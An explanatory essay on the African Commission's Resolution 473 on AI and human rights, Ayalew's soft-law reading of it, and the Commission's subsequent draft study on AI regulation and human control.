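# Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew on the African Commission's Resolution 473 on human rights and AI

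## What Resolution 473 says and what it asks of states

Resolution 473, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study*, concerns how artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and other new technologies affect human rights in Africa. The Commission, the African Union's main human rights body, adopted it on 25 February 2021 at the end of a week-long online session. In it, the Commission makes requests of African governments and one request of the African Union, and promises further research. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, one of the scholars who have written about the resolution, is a visiting fellow at the University of Sydney Law School and a postdoctoral fellow at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem as of 2026. He works on digital rights and African human rights law and, according to a profile at EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog, is writing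 a book on free expression and privacy in the digital age.

The resolution is based on the Organization of African Unity's *African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* (1981), a treaty that African leaders adopted in Nairobi and that came into force in 1986. The Charter covers individual rights such as life, health and a fair hearing, the rights of peoples to development and to their natural resources, and duties that individuals owe to others. By June 2021, 54 states had joined, every member of the African Union except Morocco, according to the *Guide to the African human rights system* (2021), which the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights prepared with the Commission. Article 1 of the Charter obliges each of those states to adopt "legislative or other measures" to give effect to its rights.

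The same treaty created the Commission, whose eleven members serve in their personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. Under Article 45 of the Charter, the Commission promotes and protects rights and interprets the text. Promotion includes carrying out studies, making recommendations to governments and formulating principles on which governments "may base their legislations". The word "may" means that each government decides whether to turn those principles into law.

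Lawyers call such standards soft law, usually defined as agreements, principles and declarations that are not legally binding, unlike hard law, which a court can enforce (AU Watch, *Soft Law Instruments*). A state that ignores a resolution violates international law only if the same conduct also breaches the Charter. Even so, the Centre for Human Rights credits the Commission's thematic resolutions with clarifying the scope of rights and giving states a standard for their own legislation. Biegon (2024), in *The impact of country-specific resolutions of the African Commission*, examined nine resolutions against named countries, chosen because their recommendations were specific enough to check, and found that immediate full compliance was rare. Resolution 473 names no country, so this finding does not apply to it directly, but a government is even less accountable for meeting a general request.

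### The concerns in the preamble

The preamble sets out the Commission's reasons in twenty recitals and is much longer than the list of requests that follows. The Commission describes AI as bringing "opportunities and perils". It mentions autonomous systems that are not under meaningful human control alongside the use of algorithms "in Google, Amazon, Facebook and Android", but does not explain what is wrong with those algorithms.

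The Commission distinguishes deepfakes, which use AI to imitate a person's face, voice or actions, from shallowfakes, which need only simple video editing software, and links both to disinformation. It is concerned about the rise of hate speech online, but also that platforms that moderate content by algorithm may remove evidence of human rights abuse or discriminate against particular populations.

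One recital, which opens with the stronger formula "noting with concern", covers privacy and the socio-economic rights to work, education, health, social security and access to social services. Another lists the fields where AI affects Charter rights, including criminal justice, border control, elections and commercial decisions. The Commission also observes that AI companies and the businesses that use their products significantly affect human rights in Africa, but that no comprehensive framework governs their operations on the continent.

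In the preamble, the Commission also says it wants African states and Africans to take part in drafting international AI policy, and wants global frameworks to give sufficient weight to African values. Its examples of these values are Ubuntu, a communitarian ethos, and freedom from the domination of one people by another, which echoes Article 19 of the Charter. A footnote explains Ubuntu as the shared humanity that connects people to each other. The preamble also cites a 2019 warning from a United Nations expert group that racially biased beliefs remain embedded in decision-making, including in computerised algorithms.

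Meaningful human control, on which the Commission later bases its boldest request, comes from the law on the right to life. In its *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015), which interprets that right, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that armed forces should contemplate using new weapons, such as remotely controlled aircraft, in hostilities only if they strengthen protection of the right to life of those affected. Any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". The wording is firmer for policing, where officers "must remain personally in control" of the actual release of force.

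A commentary at Just Security, a law and policy forum, connected the sentence on machine autonomy with the potential development of autonomous weapons. The Commission repeated that sentence in 2021 alongside a 2018 statement in which African states at United Nations talks on such weapons called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" for humans to give up control to machines. Both precedents concern the use of force, and Resolution 473 takes the idea much further.

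### The seven operative paragraphs

Five of the seven numbered paragraphs address the states that have joined the Charter. In paragraph 1, the Commission "calls on" them to ensure that the development and use of AI is compatible with the Charter and other human rights treaties. It names eleven principles, from human dignity and privacy to accountability and economic development. This is the broadest request and has the strongest legal basis, because Article 1 of the Charter already binds states to give effect to the Charter's rights. The Commission does not rank the principles, so a government that trades some privacy for economic growth can find support for both in the list.

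Paragraph 2 uses a stronger verb, "urges". It calls on states to ensure that AI from other continents is made applicable to the African context or adjusted to Africa's needs, and to seriously consider African values when they write AI rules. The stated purpose is "to address the global epistemic injustice that currently exists". Philosophers use "epistemic injustice" to mean wronging people as knowers, for instance by discounting what they know or excluding them from developing shared ideas. The Commission does not define the phrase, but read with the preamble, it seems to mean that people elsewhere build the systems, choose the data and write the rules, while Africans receive the result. Paragraph 2 therefore covers more than translation or technical tuning, but it does not specify whether the supplier, the buyer or a regulator must make the adjustments.

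Paragraph 3 also "urges" states to ensure that the use of AI is transparent and that decisions are "easily understandable to those affected". That is a demanding test for a complex statistical model, because an explanation that satisfies an auditor may mean nothing to the person whose loan or visa is at stake. Paragraph 4 returns to the softer "calls on" and asks states only to "work towards" a comprehensive legal and ethical framework. A government with a draft bill and no statute could plausibly claim to be doing so.

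In paragraph 5, the Commission calls on the African Union and regional bodies to put AI on their agendas "urgently", with the aim of creating a regional regulatory framework.

Paragraph 6 contains the resolution's strongest content but uses its mildest verb. The Commission "appeals to" states to ensure that all technologies with far-reaching consequences for humans, not just weapons, "must remain under meaningful human control". It adds that the "emerging norm" of human control should be codified as a human rights principle, meaning that an authoritative text should set it down in writing. By calling the norm "emerging", the Commission concedes that it is not yet settled law, and it does not say who should codify it. States could do so in a protocol to the Charter, or the Commission could do so in guidelines, which would have less force. *Submission of the African Commission on Human and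 Peoples' Rights' Focal Point* (Dersso, 2025), a paper for the United Nations on military AI by the commissioner in charge of the promised study, lists "the responsibility for exercising human control" among international legal standards. This is more confident than the 2021 language, but it is the Commission's own account of the law, which states need not share.

The verbs "call on", "urge" and "appeal" differ more in tone than in legal effect, since none of them creates a duty. The only verb of obligation is in paragraph 7, where the Commission "commits" itself to a study, with an African Group of Experts, to develop guidelines and norms on AI and human rights. ICNL (2025), a non-profit that submitted comments, reports that a draft was released for public comment on 8 April 2025.

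This promise drew much of the early praise. On 18 March 2021 the Centre for Human Rights (2021) commended the Commission on the resolution and called its approach proactive. It expected the guidelines to help lawmakers and policymakers deal with the complexities of AI. Its director, Frans Viljoen, said that African civil society and academics should take an active part in shaping a world that AI will increasingly influence. The Centre is sympathetic to the Commission's work on this subject, as it has observer status there and runs its own campaign on technology and rights. Its praise is evidence of interest among African rights lawyers, but doesn't show how governments received the resolution.

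### A refused claim for social security

A hypothetical case helps in judging the practical value of these paragraphs. A ministry buys a foreign AI system to screen claims for a disability grant. The supplier built it on payroll records from a country where most people have formal jobs. A market trader with a disability applies but has no payslips. The system marks the claim as probable fraud, and the ministry sends a one-line refusal.

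Four paragraphs of the resolution are directly relevant to the trader's case. Under paragraph 1, the trader can invoke equality, non-discrimination and accountability. Paragraph 2 applies because the system is imported, so the ministry should have made sure it could handle claimants who work informally. In its 2010 guidelines on economic, social and cultural rights, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had already told states to establish social protection for workers in both the formal and the informal sector. Paragraph 3 fits the trader's grievance most closely, since a one-line refusal does not explain the decision. Paragraph 6 applies if losing a grant counts as a far-reaching consequence. The preamble supports that reading because it uses the same phrase for AI's effects on socio-economic rights, including social security. The Commission does not say whether an official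 who approves refusals in bulk is exercising meaningful control.

The trader's lawyer can cite the resolution in an appeal as the Commission's view of what the Charter implies for automated decisions, and a campaign group can take it to the ministry or to parliament. But the resolution gives the trader no right to see the model, to have a human official decide the case again, or to receive compensation, and nothing to enforce against the supplier.

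Anything enforceable has to come from national law or the Charter. The Charter provides for equal protection of the law in Article 3, an appeal to national bodies against violations of fundamental rights in Article 7, equal access to public services in Article 13 and special protection for disabled people in Article 18. It has no express right to social security, as Social Protection and Human Rights points out in *The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights*, although parts of one may follow from the provisions on health, age and disability. The Commission has since taken a firmer position in *General Comment 7* (2022), which counts social security among the human rights that the Charter guarantees to all. The preamble to the African Union's 2022 *Protocol to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* on social protection reaffirms that social protection is a human right, but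 a protocol binds only the states that ratify it.

Nigeria has made the Charter part of its domestic law, so the trader could rely on it in a national court there. A complainant would normally have to exhaust local remedies before going to the Commission. According to the Centre for Human Rights, any individual or non-governmental organisation may bring a complaint, and the Commission has excused poor complainants from going through the national courts first. Complaints can only be brought against states. If the Commission finds a violation, its findings are "not formally binding", though the Centre says states take serious note of them.

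### Gaps in the wording

The points in this paragraph come from a reading of the resolution, not from Ayalew. The Commission defines shallowfakes, deepfakes and Ubuntu in footnotes, but not AI or meaningful human control. Leaving AI undefined may do little harm, because "other new and emerging technologies" is broad enough to cover most systems that anyone would argue about, and a fixed definition from early 2021 might have aged badly. Leaving meaningful human control undefined is more serious, because paragraph 6 depends entirely on what counts as control.

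The resolution sets no deadline for states, the African Union or the study. The closest it comes is the word "urgently" in paragraph 5. It also doesn't prohibit any use of AI. It mentions police and border systems only in the preamble, as uses with implications for rights. Even for machines that select human targets, the Commission asks for human control rather than a ban.

Resolution 473 also does not ask governments to report on what they have done. It could have used the reports that Article 62 of the Charter already requires from each state every two years on its measures to give effect to Charter rights. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights used this process in General Comment 7, which includes guidance on what states should report about social services. The Commission can still raise AI when it examines a state's report, but governments cannot learn from Resolution 473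 what they would have to show.

No operative paragraph of the resolution addresses a company, although the preamble names several and regrets that no framework governs AI businesses. The resolution affects a supplier only if a state legislates or writes the Commission's principles into a purchasing contract. General Comment 7 again differs, because in it the Commission also deals with private actors' own duty to respect human rights.

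## Ayalew's reading of the resolution as African soft law

Ayalew's published remarks on Resolution 473 are brief. The main one is in Part 1 of *Thinking globally, acting regionally*, his two-part post on a Hebrew University blog, dated 31 January 2025. He lists the resolution among the standards that he says show the African Commission's leadership on digital rights, but he doesn't discuss its individual paragraphs. In May 2025, he and Yuval Shany sent the Commission an expert submission on its draft study. The submission is recorded in the *Publications* list of Three Generations of Digital Human Rights, the research project that Shany directs and where Ayalew works.

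Ayalew's reading of the resolution depends on his wider argument in Part 1 that the world needs regional human rights systems as well as a universal one. He complains that scholars of digital rights neglect the African and Inter-American systems, which "barely make it beyond the footnotes".

### Why regional systems matter

Ayalew begins by arguing that human rights are universal but people apply them through their own cultures, and that a single way of applying them would impose one culture's standards on everyone. He takes this from the American Anthropological Association, which intervened in 1947 while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The association argued that people form their personalities through their culture and that nobody has found a scientific way to rank cultures. It concluded that standards are relative to the culture they come from.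 Ayalew takes a more moderate position, describing regional systems as grounded in relativism "and at times universalism". Taken to its limit, the association's conclusion would let a government reject the Commission's own texts as foreign to local custom.

He also expects regional bodies to enforce rights in ways better suited to local conditions than the UN can. The African, European and Inter-American systems were all founded on treaties whose preambles commit them to realising the Universal Declaration in their own regions, and a regional treaty can define rights in terms that people there recognise. His example is the African Charter's rights of peoples. However, being closer to a problem does not ensure that a regional body is effective, and Tunisia has since become the fifth state to withdraw the right of individuals and non-governmental organisations to take cases directly to the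 African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *African Union* page.

Ayalew's remaining reason is political. He argues that international law developed in ways that served Western political and economic interests, and that regional law offers an alternative. He quotes Judge Ammoun of the International Court of Justice, who wrote in 1970 that Latin American states had developed norms to protect themselves against more powerful industrialised states. Ayalew therefore calls regional law "essentially a militant concept". In Part 2 of the post, he describes this function as "advancing subaltern norms", meaning norms from people whom dominant powers have marginalised. The Commission makes a similar complaint in Resolution 473 when it asks states to address global epistemic injustice, though Ayalew does not draw the connection.

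### Africa as a "norm leader"

Ayalew argues that the African system is a "norm leader" that outsiders overlook. He builds on work by Okafor and Dzah, who credit the system with contributing norms on self-determination, development and a healthy environment. Ayalew thinks this argument is even stronger for digital rights, and looks for evidence in African Union policy, the Commission's standards and the decisions of African courts.

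Much of this evidence of African leadership is about timing. The African Union adopted its African Digital Compact, a policy document on technology and development, in July 2024, a couple of months before the UN adopted its own digital compact. In it, the African Union asks states to make internet access affordable, especially in rural and underserved communities, and to pass comprehensive laws on digital rights and data protection. But leadership involves having followers as well as acting early, and Ayalew gives no example of the UN or another region taking up an African digital standard.

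For the Commission, he picks out five texts as the most notable:

- the 2017 guidelines on access to information and elections;
- the 2019 *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa*;
- Resolution 473, from 2021;
- a 2024 resolution on internet shutdowns and elections;
- a 2024 resolution on data access as a tool for human rights and development.

Resolution 473 is the only one of the five whose title mentions AI. Its title is also the only one to announce a study, so the resolution is partly a promise of later standards.

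### What soft law can do

Ayalew accepts that such texts are generally regarded as non-binding, but he argues that they matter because they give states "readily available model laws to emulate", help shape what states do, and provide a source of *opinio juris* (states' belief that the law requires a practice).

The point about models fits the 2019 declaration well. Tomiwa Ilori, writing in the *African Human Rights Law Journal*, also values that declaration for the guidance it gives African states on digital rights. Resolution 473 is much less useful as a model because it offers legislators principles and requests rather than provisions to copy.

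Ayalew's earlier work complicates the claim about behaviour. In *The Emerging role of African Sub-Regional Courts in Protecting Human Rights*, Nyinevi and Ayalew (2022) recall that the Commission told states in 2016 to respect and protect free expression on the internet, and in 2019 declared that people must have the same rights online as offline. Governments went on shutting down the internet. Nigeria banned Twitter in June 2021, and in 2022 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, held that the ban violated freedom of expression. The applicants relied on the African Charter and other treaties that bind Nigeria. This suggests that soft law is weakest where a government badly wants to do the opposite, but it doesn't prove that soft law has no influence, since nobody can count the shutdowns that governments decided against.

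### Can the Commission supply *opinio juris*?

Ayalew's most ambitious claim concerns customary international law, which can bind states without a treaty. A customary rule requires a general practice and states' acceptance of that practice as law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained how to identify both elements in its 2018 conclusions. Under those conclusions, mainly the practice of states counts, though the practice of international organisations also counts in certain cases. Evidence of acceptance as law also comes mainly from states. It includes their public statements, legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence, court decisions and treaties, as well as their conduct in connection with the resolutions of international organisations.

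Resolution 473 does poorly on this test. UN General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of what states believe because governments vote on them and often explain their votes. The African Commission's eleven members sit in a personal capacity and no government votes on its resolutions, so Resolution 473 is evidence of what eleven experts thought in February 2021. Even they described the norm on human control as "emerging".

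The best reply is that Ayalew calls such standards a *source* of *opinio juris*, which need not mean that they are *opinio juris* already. On this reading, the commissioners set out a standard, which becomes *opinio juris* only if governments accept it as law. A parliament might pass a law on human control of AI, with the government explaining that the Charter requires it, or a foreign ministry might cite the resolution at the UN as a statement of existing law. The International Law Commission accepts both kinds of evidence. Its conclusions also recognise regional custom, which depends only on practice and acceptance among the states concerned, so African states could develop a rule among themselves before persuading other states.

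African governments' silence on Resolution 473 would not be enough to show that they accept it. A state's failure to object can count as acceptance only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A non-binding request from a body of experts rarely calls for a formal protest. Ayalew's claim could be right about a standard that many African governments have adopted and described as law, but he names no government that has done this with Resolution 473.

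A lawyer who wants to use the resolution may not need to rely on customary law, because the Charter is already binding and the resolution can be used to interpret it. This argument is more modest than Ayalew's and easier to defend.

### The right to a human decision

Ayalew's best example of an African lead over the UN comes from the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cyber security and personal data protection that the African Union adopted in 2014. Ayalew reads its Article 14(5) as a new digital right, the right to a human decision. The article protects people from decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them significantly, if those decisions are based solely on automated processing of data to evaluate something about them.

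The market trader whose disability claim a ministry's system marked as fraud could rely on this article if no person reviewed the refusal and the trader's country had ratified the convention and given it effect. But if an official signed the refusal, the ministry could say that the decision did not rest solely on automated processing, even if the official had approved hundreds of refusals that morning. The article is easier to avoid than the resolution's request for meaningful human control because it is more precise.

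Ayalew contrasts the article with the UN system, which in his view "has yet to develop new digital rights regarding artificial intelligence". In *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination*, published on EJIL:Talk! in November 2025, Shany and Ayalew explain that UN bodies prefer to apply existing rights to the internet. This is partly because they fear that adding rights would devalue existing ones ("rights inflation"), and partly because states would struggle to agree on new ones.

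In Europe, however, Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 data protection directive had set out almost the same right nineteen years earlier. It covered decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated processing, and gave examples of what the processing might evaluate, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It also allowed exceptions. A company could make an automated decision when entering into or performing a contract if it granted the customer's request or offered safeguards, such as letting the customer give their point of view. A national law could also authorise automated decisions if it protected the person's interests. Article 14(5) contains no such exceptions, which makes its wording stricter. But it also lacks the safeguards attached to them, so it is less clear about what a person can ask for after an automated decision.

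Ayalew himself repeats the criticism that the drafters of the Malabo Convention relied too heavily on the 1995 directive. His evidence is another article, on correcting and erasing data, which shares the word "block" with the directive. He does not extend the point to automated decisions, though the resemblance there is just as clear. This resemblance fits poorly with his case against Eurocentric law, because one of his main examples of African leadership closely follows a European text. His report on a July 2025 meeting of experts, *Pretoria Consultations on the need for, and feasibility of, an International AI Bill*, describes a presentation in which Shany put the convention alongside Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty. That comparison is fairer, because Africa was ahead of the UN on this right but not ahead of Europe.

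The lead is also limited within Africa. Most African Union states had not ratified the convention by February 2024, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024).

Resolution 473 does not cite the Malabo Convention, possibly because the convention came into force only in 2023. The Commission did, however, cite other texts that were not binding. Citing the convention would have helped support the principle of human control, for which the Commission relied on precedents about weapons and policing. Article 14(5) of the convention concerns ordinary decisions about people's lives, and the resolution tries to extend human control to such decisions.

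### The common position on cyberspace

African governments set out their own position on digital questions in January 2024, when the African Union's Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted a Common African Position on how international law applies in cyberspace, including a section on human rights, according to EJIL:Talk!. Unlike the Commission in Resolution 473, the council recalls the Malabo Convention in its preamble, which CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* reproduces.

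This document is a much better candidate for *opinio juris* than anything the Commission has written. In a November 2024 post, Ayalew and Shany write that it reflects the views of the African Union's 55 member states. Other lawyers treat it the same way. *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, uses it to update the list of states that hold that merely breaking into a computer system violates a country's sovereignty. Before the common position, only France, Iran and Switzerland had taken that view. A council of fifteen states may not be able to speak for all 55, but its members are governments, unlike the Commission's.

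Ayalew and Shany judge the document using the three generations of digital human rights, a scheme Shany developed with Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky. The Delhi advocate Rudraksh Lakra describes the scheme in *Divergent Digital Futures* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). The first generation applies existing rights online, so that free speech covers a social media post as well as a pamphlet. The second consists of new rights for digital life, such as access to the internet, the right to be forgotten and the right not to be subject to automated decisions. In the third, new actors such as digital platforms acquire rights and duties.

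According to the summary in Three Generations of Digital Human Rights' *updates*, Ayalew and Shany wrote that the African Union had missed the chance to lead in defining new digital rights. They also wanted it to give more weight to African communal values and to clarify what states owe to people outside their own territory, which is still debated when one state intercepts communications in another. Lakra agrees that the document contains no specific second-generation rights, but views it more favourably. The document links the digital divide to the enjoyment of human rights and pays attention to women, children, older people and people with disabilities. It also covers the accountability of technology businesses, which a European Union statement from later that year does not mention.

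The absence of second-generation rights from the common position matters for Ayalew's argument about custom. If African governments believed that international law already guaranteed a human decision, the common position was an obvious place to say so. They recalled the treaty that contains the right but did not specify the right itself. This omission leaves Ayalew without the clearest evidence he could have had, though it does not amount to a denial, because the document covers many other subjects, from sovereignty to the use of force.

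Ayalew does not sort Resolution 473 into the three generations. Judging by its wording, most of it belongs to the first, since the Commission mainly asks states to make AI compatible with existing rights. The request to codify human control suggests the second. The third hardly appears, because the Commission addresses none of its requests to companies.

### Beyond soft law

Ayalew argues that, given the Commission's broad mandate under the Charter, one could reasonably expect it to go beyond writing standards and take "proactive and concrete steps" to protect and advance digital rights across the continent. He does not specify those steps in Part 1.

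Ayalew reports that several experts at the Pretoria meeting leaned the other way. They saw declarations, resolutions and guidelines as the pragmatic choice because states have long resisted binding treaties. The two views are compatible if "concrete steps" means using powers the Commission already has, such as deciding complaints and questioning governments about their reports, since neither needs a new treaty. The Commission had also promised a study, but when Ayalew published Part 1, almost four years after Resolution 473, it had not yet released a draft for public comment.

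## The study that the resolution promised, 2023 to 2026

The Commission took just over four years to publish a draft of the study promised in paragraph 7. Work began with an inception workshop in 2023. Solomon Ayele Dersso, the Commission's focal point for the study, led the later stages, at first with Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, its special rapporteur on freedom of expression. According to Dersso's *Inter-Session Activity Report* (2024), the two commissioners convened experts to review an initial draft. This validation meeting took place in Nairobi in May 2024. A wider consultation followed in Kigali on 30 September and 1 October, with human rights practitioners and people from the technology industry. Later in October, Dersso held a panel on AI and critical minerals at the Commission's public session, where states could respond to the draft's early findings.

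The Centre for Human Rights gave technical support, and through it the law professor Thompson Chengeta worked on the study as a consultant, as Dersso acknowledges in his 2025 submission to the United Nations. The drafters often cite Chengeta's extensive writing on autonomous weapons. The Commission released the draft for comment on 8 April 2025.

### What the drafters examined

The Commission's draft, *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), runs to more than 120 pages. Its drafters reviewed the existing literature, interviewed developers, officials and members of marginalised communities, analysed treaties, cases and statutes, and compared Africa with other regions. They also drew on critical race theory, feminism and decolonial thought to examine who holds power over the technology. They do not give the number of interviews. They attribute many of their main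 points to unnamed "stakeholders" at Kigali, so readers can't tell whether a government, a company or a campaign group wanted a particular recommendation.

Most of the draft goes through the rights in the African Charter and related treaties one at a time. The civil and political rights include dignity, equality, life, liberty, a fair trial, religion, expression, assembly, movement and voting. The draft then covers property, work, health and education, followed by the rights of peoples to self-determination, development, peace and a clean environment. Another part covers groups such as women, children, older people and people with disabilities.

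The drafters promise to define the key terms in Resolution 473 but move on to the problems without defining them. Their examples indicate the scope they intend: facial recognition, predictive policing, border screening, content moderation, deepfakes, medical diagnosis, automated hiring and autonomous weapons. They mention chatbots briefly, as a source of religious guidance. They do not discuss AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, in the chapters on the problem, the legal framework and governance, or in the recommendations. They come closest when they ask whether the Charter's duties on individuals could extend to "AI entities themselves", a question they leave open. Rules on automated decisions could still cover an agent that refuses a benefit claim, but the drafters do not consider who would be responsible for a series of actions that nobody approved individually.

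Some of the legal analysis is sharper than anything in Resolution 473. Many governments' AI strategies promise the "mitigation of bias", but the drafters object that human rights treaties oblige states to prohibit and eliminate discrimination, not just to reduce it. They also doubt that "algorithmic fairness" is enough, because it relies on statistical measures, whereas the legal right depends on context. On the drafters' reading, a ministry that halved the rate at which its system wrongly accuses informal workers of fraud would still have to deal with the discrimination that remained.

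A police officer may use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and the drafters reason that this judgment depends on awareness of the situation. They conclude that the law excludes algorithmic decisions on lethal force "without exception", whereas the Commission asked only for human control in Resolution 473. On fair trials, they point out that an appeal usually challenges the reasons for a decision, so a court that relies on an opaque system may leave the losing side with no reasons to challenge, as happened to the market trader with the one-line refusal.

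Other passages are much weaker. The drafters credit predictive policing with reducing wrongful arrests, but in the next paragraph they warn that it may lead police to target particular communities. They cite academic articles for both claims but give no example from an African police force. Among other criticisms, *Comments and Input*, a joint submission by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) and African partners including the digital policy organisation CIPESA and the Women of Uganda Network, says that the chapter on civil and political rights lacks specific examples from Africa. It suggests adding the use of AI in elections and in policing assemblies in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda. The drafters do give one grave case elsewhere, the killing of an Ethiopian professor during the Tigray war after incitement spread on social media.

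Privacy is the most surprising gap, because the Commission named it among the principles in Resolution 473. The drafters mention surveillance and data exploitation in many places but give privacy no section of its own, perhaps because the Charter contains no express right to privacy. ICNL argues that the drafters could still have relied on the Commission's repeated treatment of privacy as implied by other Charter rights. In its submission, ICNL also points out that the section on association and assembly covers only assembly, omitting, for example, the use of AI to track the funding of groups that criticise the government.

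### Whether existing law is enough

The drafters say that existing human rights law applies to AI but does not go far enough. Africa has no dedicated laws covering AI as a whole, and the drafters describe related laws, such as those on data protection, as scattered. They also argue that human rights law developed on the assumptions that people make the important decisions and that states hold most of the power over people's lives. Autonomous systems undermine the first assumption, and large technology companies undermine the second.

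This is plausible, but the drafters devote little more than a page to whether existing law is adequate. They do not go through the data protection laws to find what is missing. Their list of relevant African treaties omits the Malabo Convention, even though it was in force by 2025 and its article on automated decisions covers one of the gaps they describe.

To help fill the gap, the drafters use the concept of meaningful human control, which they explain as people keeping authority over decisions that affect fundamental rights. That is a little more than the Commission offered in 2021, but it doesn't settle the case of the official who approves refusals in bulk. The drafters support the idea with the 2015 passage about weapons rather than the broader paragraph 6 of Resolution 473, and none of their recommendations takes up that paragraph's request to codify the norm.

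### The place of African values

The drafters report that participants at Kigali thought ethics could fill gaps in the law, identify harms that need regulation, and set a standard higher than the legal minimum. Participants also thought that Western frameworks dominate these discussions. The drafters therefore want AI policy and design to reflect solidarity, respect and Ubuntu, and they find a legal basis for this in the Charter. Its preamble refers to the values of African civilisation, Article 17 requires states to promote the community's morals and traditional values, and Article 29 gives individuals a duty to preserve "positive African cultural values".

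The drafters say that the first step is to work out which values a system should embody. They name several broad ones but do not show how any of them would change a credit score or a hiring tool. They also do not deal with conflicts between values. For example, a government could invoke community morals against sexual minorities, who have their own section in the draft's table of contents. The word "positive" in Article 29 could arguably exclude customs that discriminate, but the drafters do not develop the point.

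### Recommendations and the framework convention

The drafters recommend that states assess AI's effects on human rights, train officials and have independent regulators that can monitor systems, enforce standards and handle grievances. They recommend that developers assess human rights risks before building or deploying a system, design for local languages and set up complaint channels. The drafters go beyond Resolution 473 by addressing companies directly.

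They also claim, unusually, that the Charter's individual duties can bind companies as legal persons. These duties include consideration for other people's rights and the community's security, so they would fit a careless supplier well. But the Commission hears complaints only against states, and the drafters propose no forum where the trader could enforce such a duty against the company that built the system.

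The recommendations to the Commission and the African Union start with texts that the Commission can adopt alone and end with a treaty that needs governments' agreement. The Commission would first adopt two declarations, one on civilian AI and one on military AI. It would then draft a model law, as it did for access to information in 2013, covering data protection, algorithmic transparency, accountability and discrimination. Parliaments could adapt the model law to their own legal systems. The last step would be a binding African Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights.

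A framework convention sets out broad principles and obligations, and states later add detailed agreements, usually called protocols. The drafters favour this form because AI changes quickly and a detailed treaty might soon be out of date. They take something different from each of four existing treaties:

- The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI supplies principles such as transparency and accountability, to which Africa could add data justice and fair use of minerals.
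- The United Nations climate convention shows how states can agree on principles first and negotiate details later, as they did in the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.
- The World Health Organization's tobacco convention combines minimum standards for every member with freedom to adopt stricter ones.
- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows new protocols for new threats, as with blinding lasers.

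An African treaty of this kind would commit all its members to prevent the exploitation of vulnerable people, ensure fair access to AI and protect the rights to development and security. Later protocols could cover surveillance, automated decision-making or environmental damage. In the trader's case, the treaty itself would probably provide only a general principle of accountability. A right to have an official reconsider the claim would come later, in the protocol on automated decisions, and would apply only if the trader's country joined that protocol.

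The drafters' claim that this approach would embed critical protections "immediately" is too optimistic, given that the Malabo Convention took nine years to come into force. The flexibility that makes a framework convention easier to sign also lets governments put off the provisions they find most burdensome. The drafters do not say how many ratifications the treaty would need, who would monitor it or whether individuals could complain under it. They do propose a working group and a special rapporteur on AI within the Commission, and both could start work without a treaty.

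### The case against the recommendations

The most serious objection from ICNL and its partners is that the draft's analysis does not support its recommendations. Their main example is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which they say the drafters offer as a model without first assessing what it contains or whether it would reduce the risks the draft identifies in Africa. The draft supports this criticism, because in the chapter on existing law the drafters describe the Council of Europe as still developing the convention, and a few pages later they call it "recently adopted".

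ICNL also criticizes the drafters for reasoning that weak laws call for new ones. If a country's data protection law fails because the regulator has no staff, a treaty will not help much, but money for enforcement might. The drafters do not distinguish that case from one in which the law itself has a gap. The submission similarly notes that they describe weaknesses in national AI strategies without saying whether governments lack capacity or political will.

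The partners' other main complaint is that many recommendations are vague and outside the Commission's power. For example, only governments can conclude a treaty. One of the study's stated aims was to show how the Commission could use its complaints procedure and its review of state reports to deal with AI, but the recommendations include neither. Both could supply the concrete steps that Ayalew calls for.

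In their submission, the partners also want governments to stop using facial recognition and similar tools until they have comprehensive safeguards, which is stricter than anything the drafters recommend. They want governments to be more open about how they buy AI and to give civil society a larger role in making policy. The last request is partly self-interested, but that doesn't weaken their criticism of the draft, which any reader can check against the text.

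### No sign of a final study

Dersso (2026), in *Working Group on Extractive Industries, Environment and Human Rights Violations*, reported in May that the technical expert had updated the draft in response to comments and was completing a final revision for the Commission to consider and adopt in July. The revised text is not public, so readers cannot judge whether it addresses the objections about privacy, African evidence and the basis for the recommendations.

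The communiqué from the July session (ACHPR, 2026) lists the documents that commissioners adopted and those that they only reviewed, and the AI study is in neither group. The Commission scheduled another private session for 21 September to 1 October. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that it has adopted the study, which on the available record is still a draft.

The Commission's parallel study on climate change, which Dersso also led, has moved faster. ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026) records that the Commission adopted the study in the spring, along with a resolution to develop guidelines on climate change. If the AI study follows the same route, the Commission will adopt it first and then start drafting the guidelines it promised African governments in 2021.

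### The Commission's other work on technology

The Commission has used Resolution 473 at the United Nations. In 2024 Dersso sent the Secretary-General a submission on lethal autonomous weapons that drew on the resolution and called for effective and meaningful human control. Dersso says that African Union states have also referred to the resolution, and to the Commission's comment on the right to life, in United Nations discussions of these weapons. This is the best available support for Ayalew's claim about *opinio juris* because it concerns governments and not just commissioners. But Dersso does not name the states or say whether they cited the resolution as existing law, and the discussions were only about weapons.

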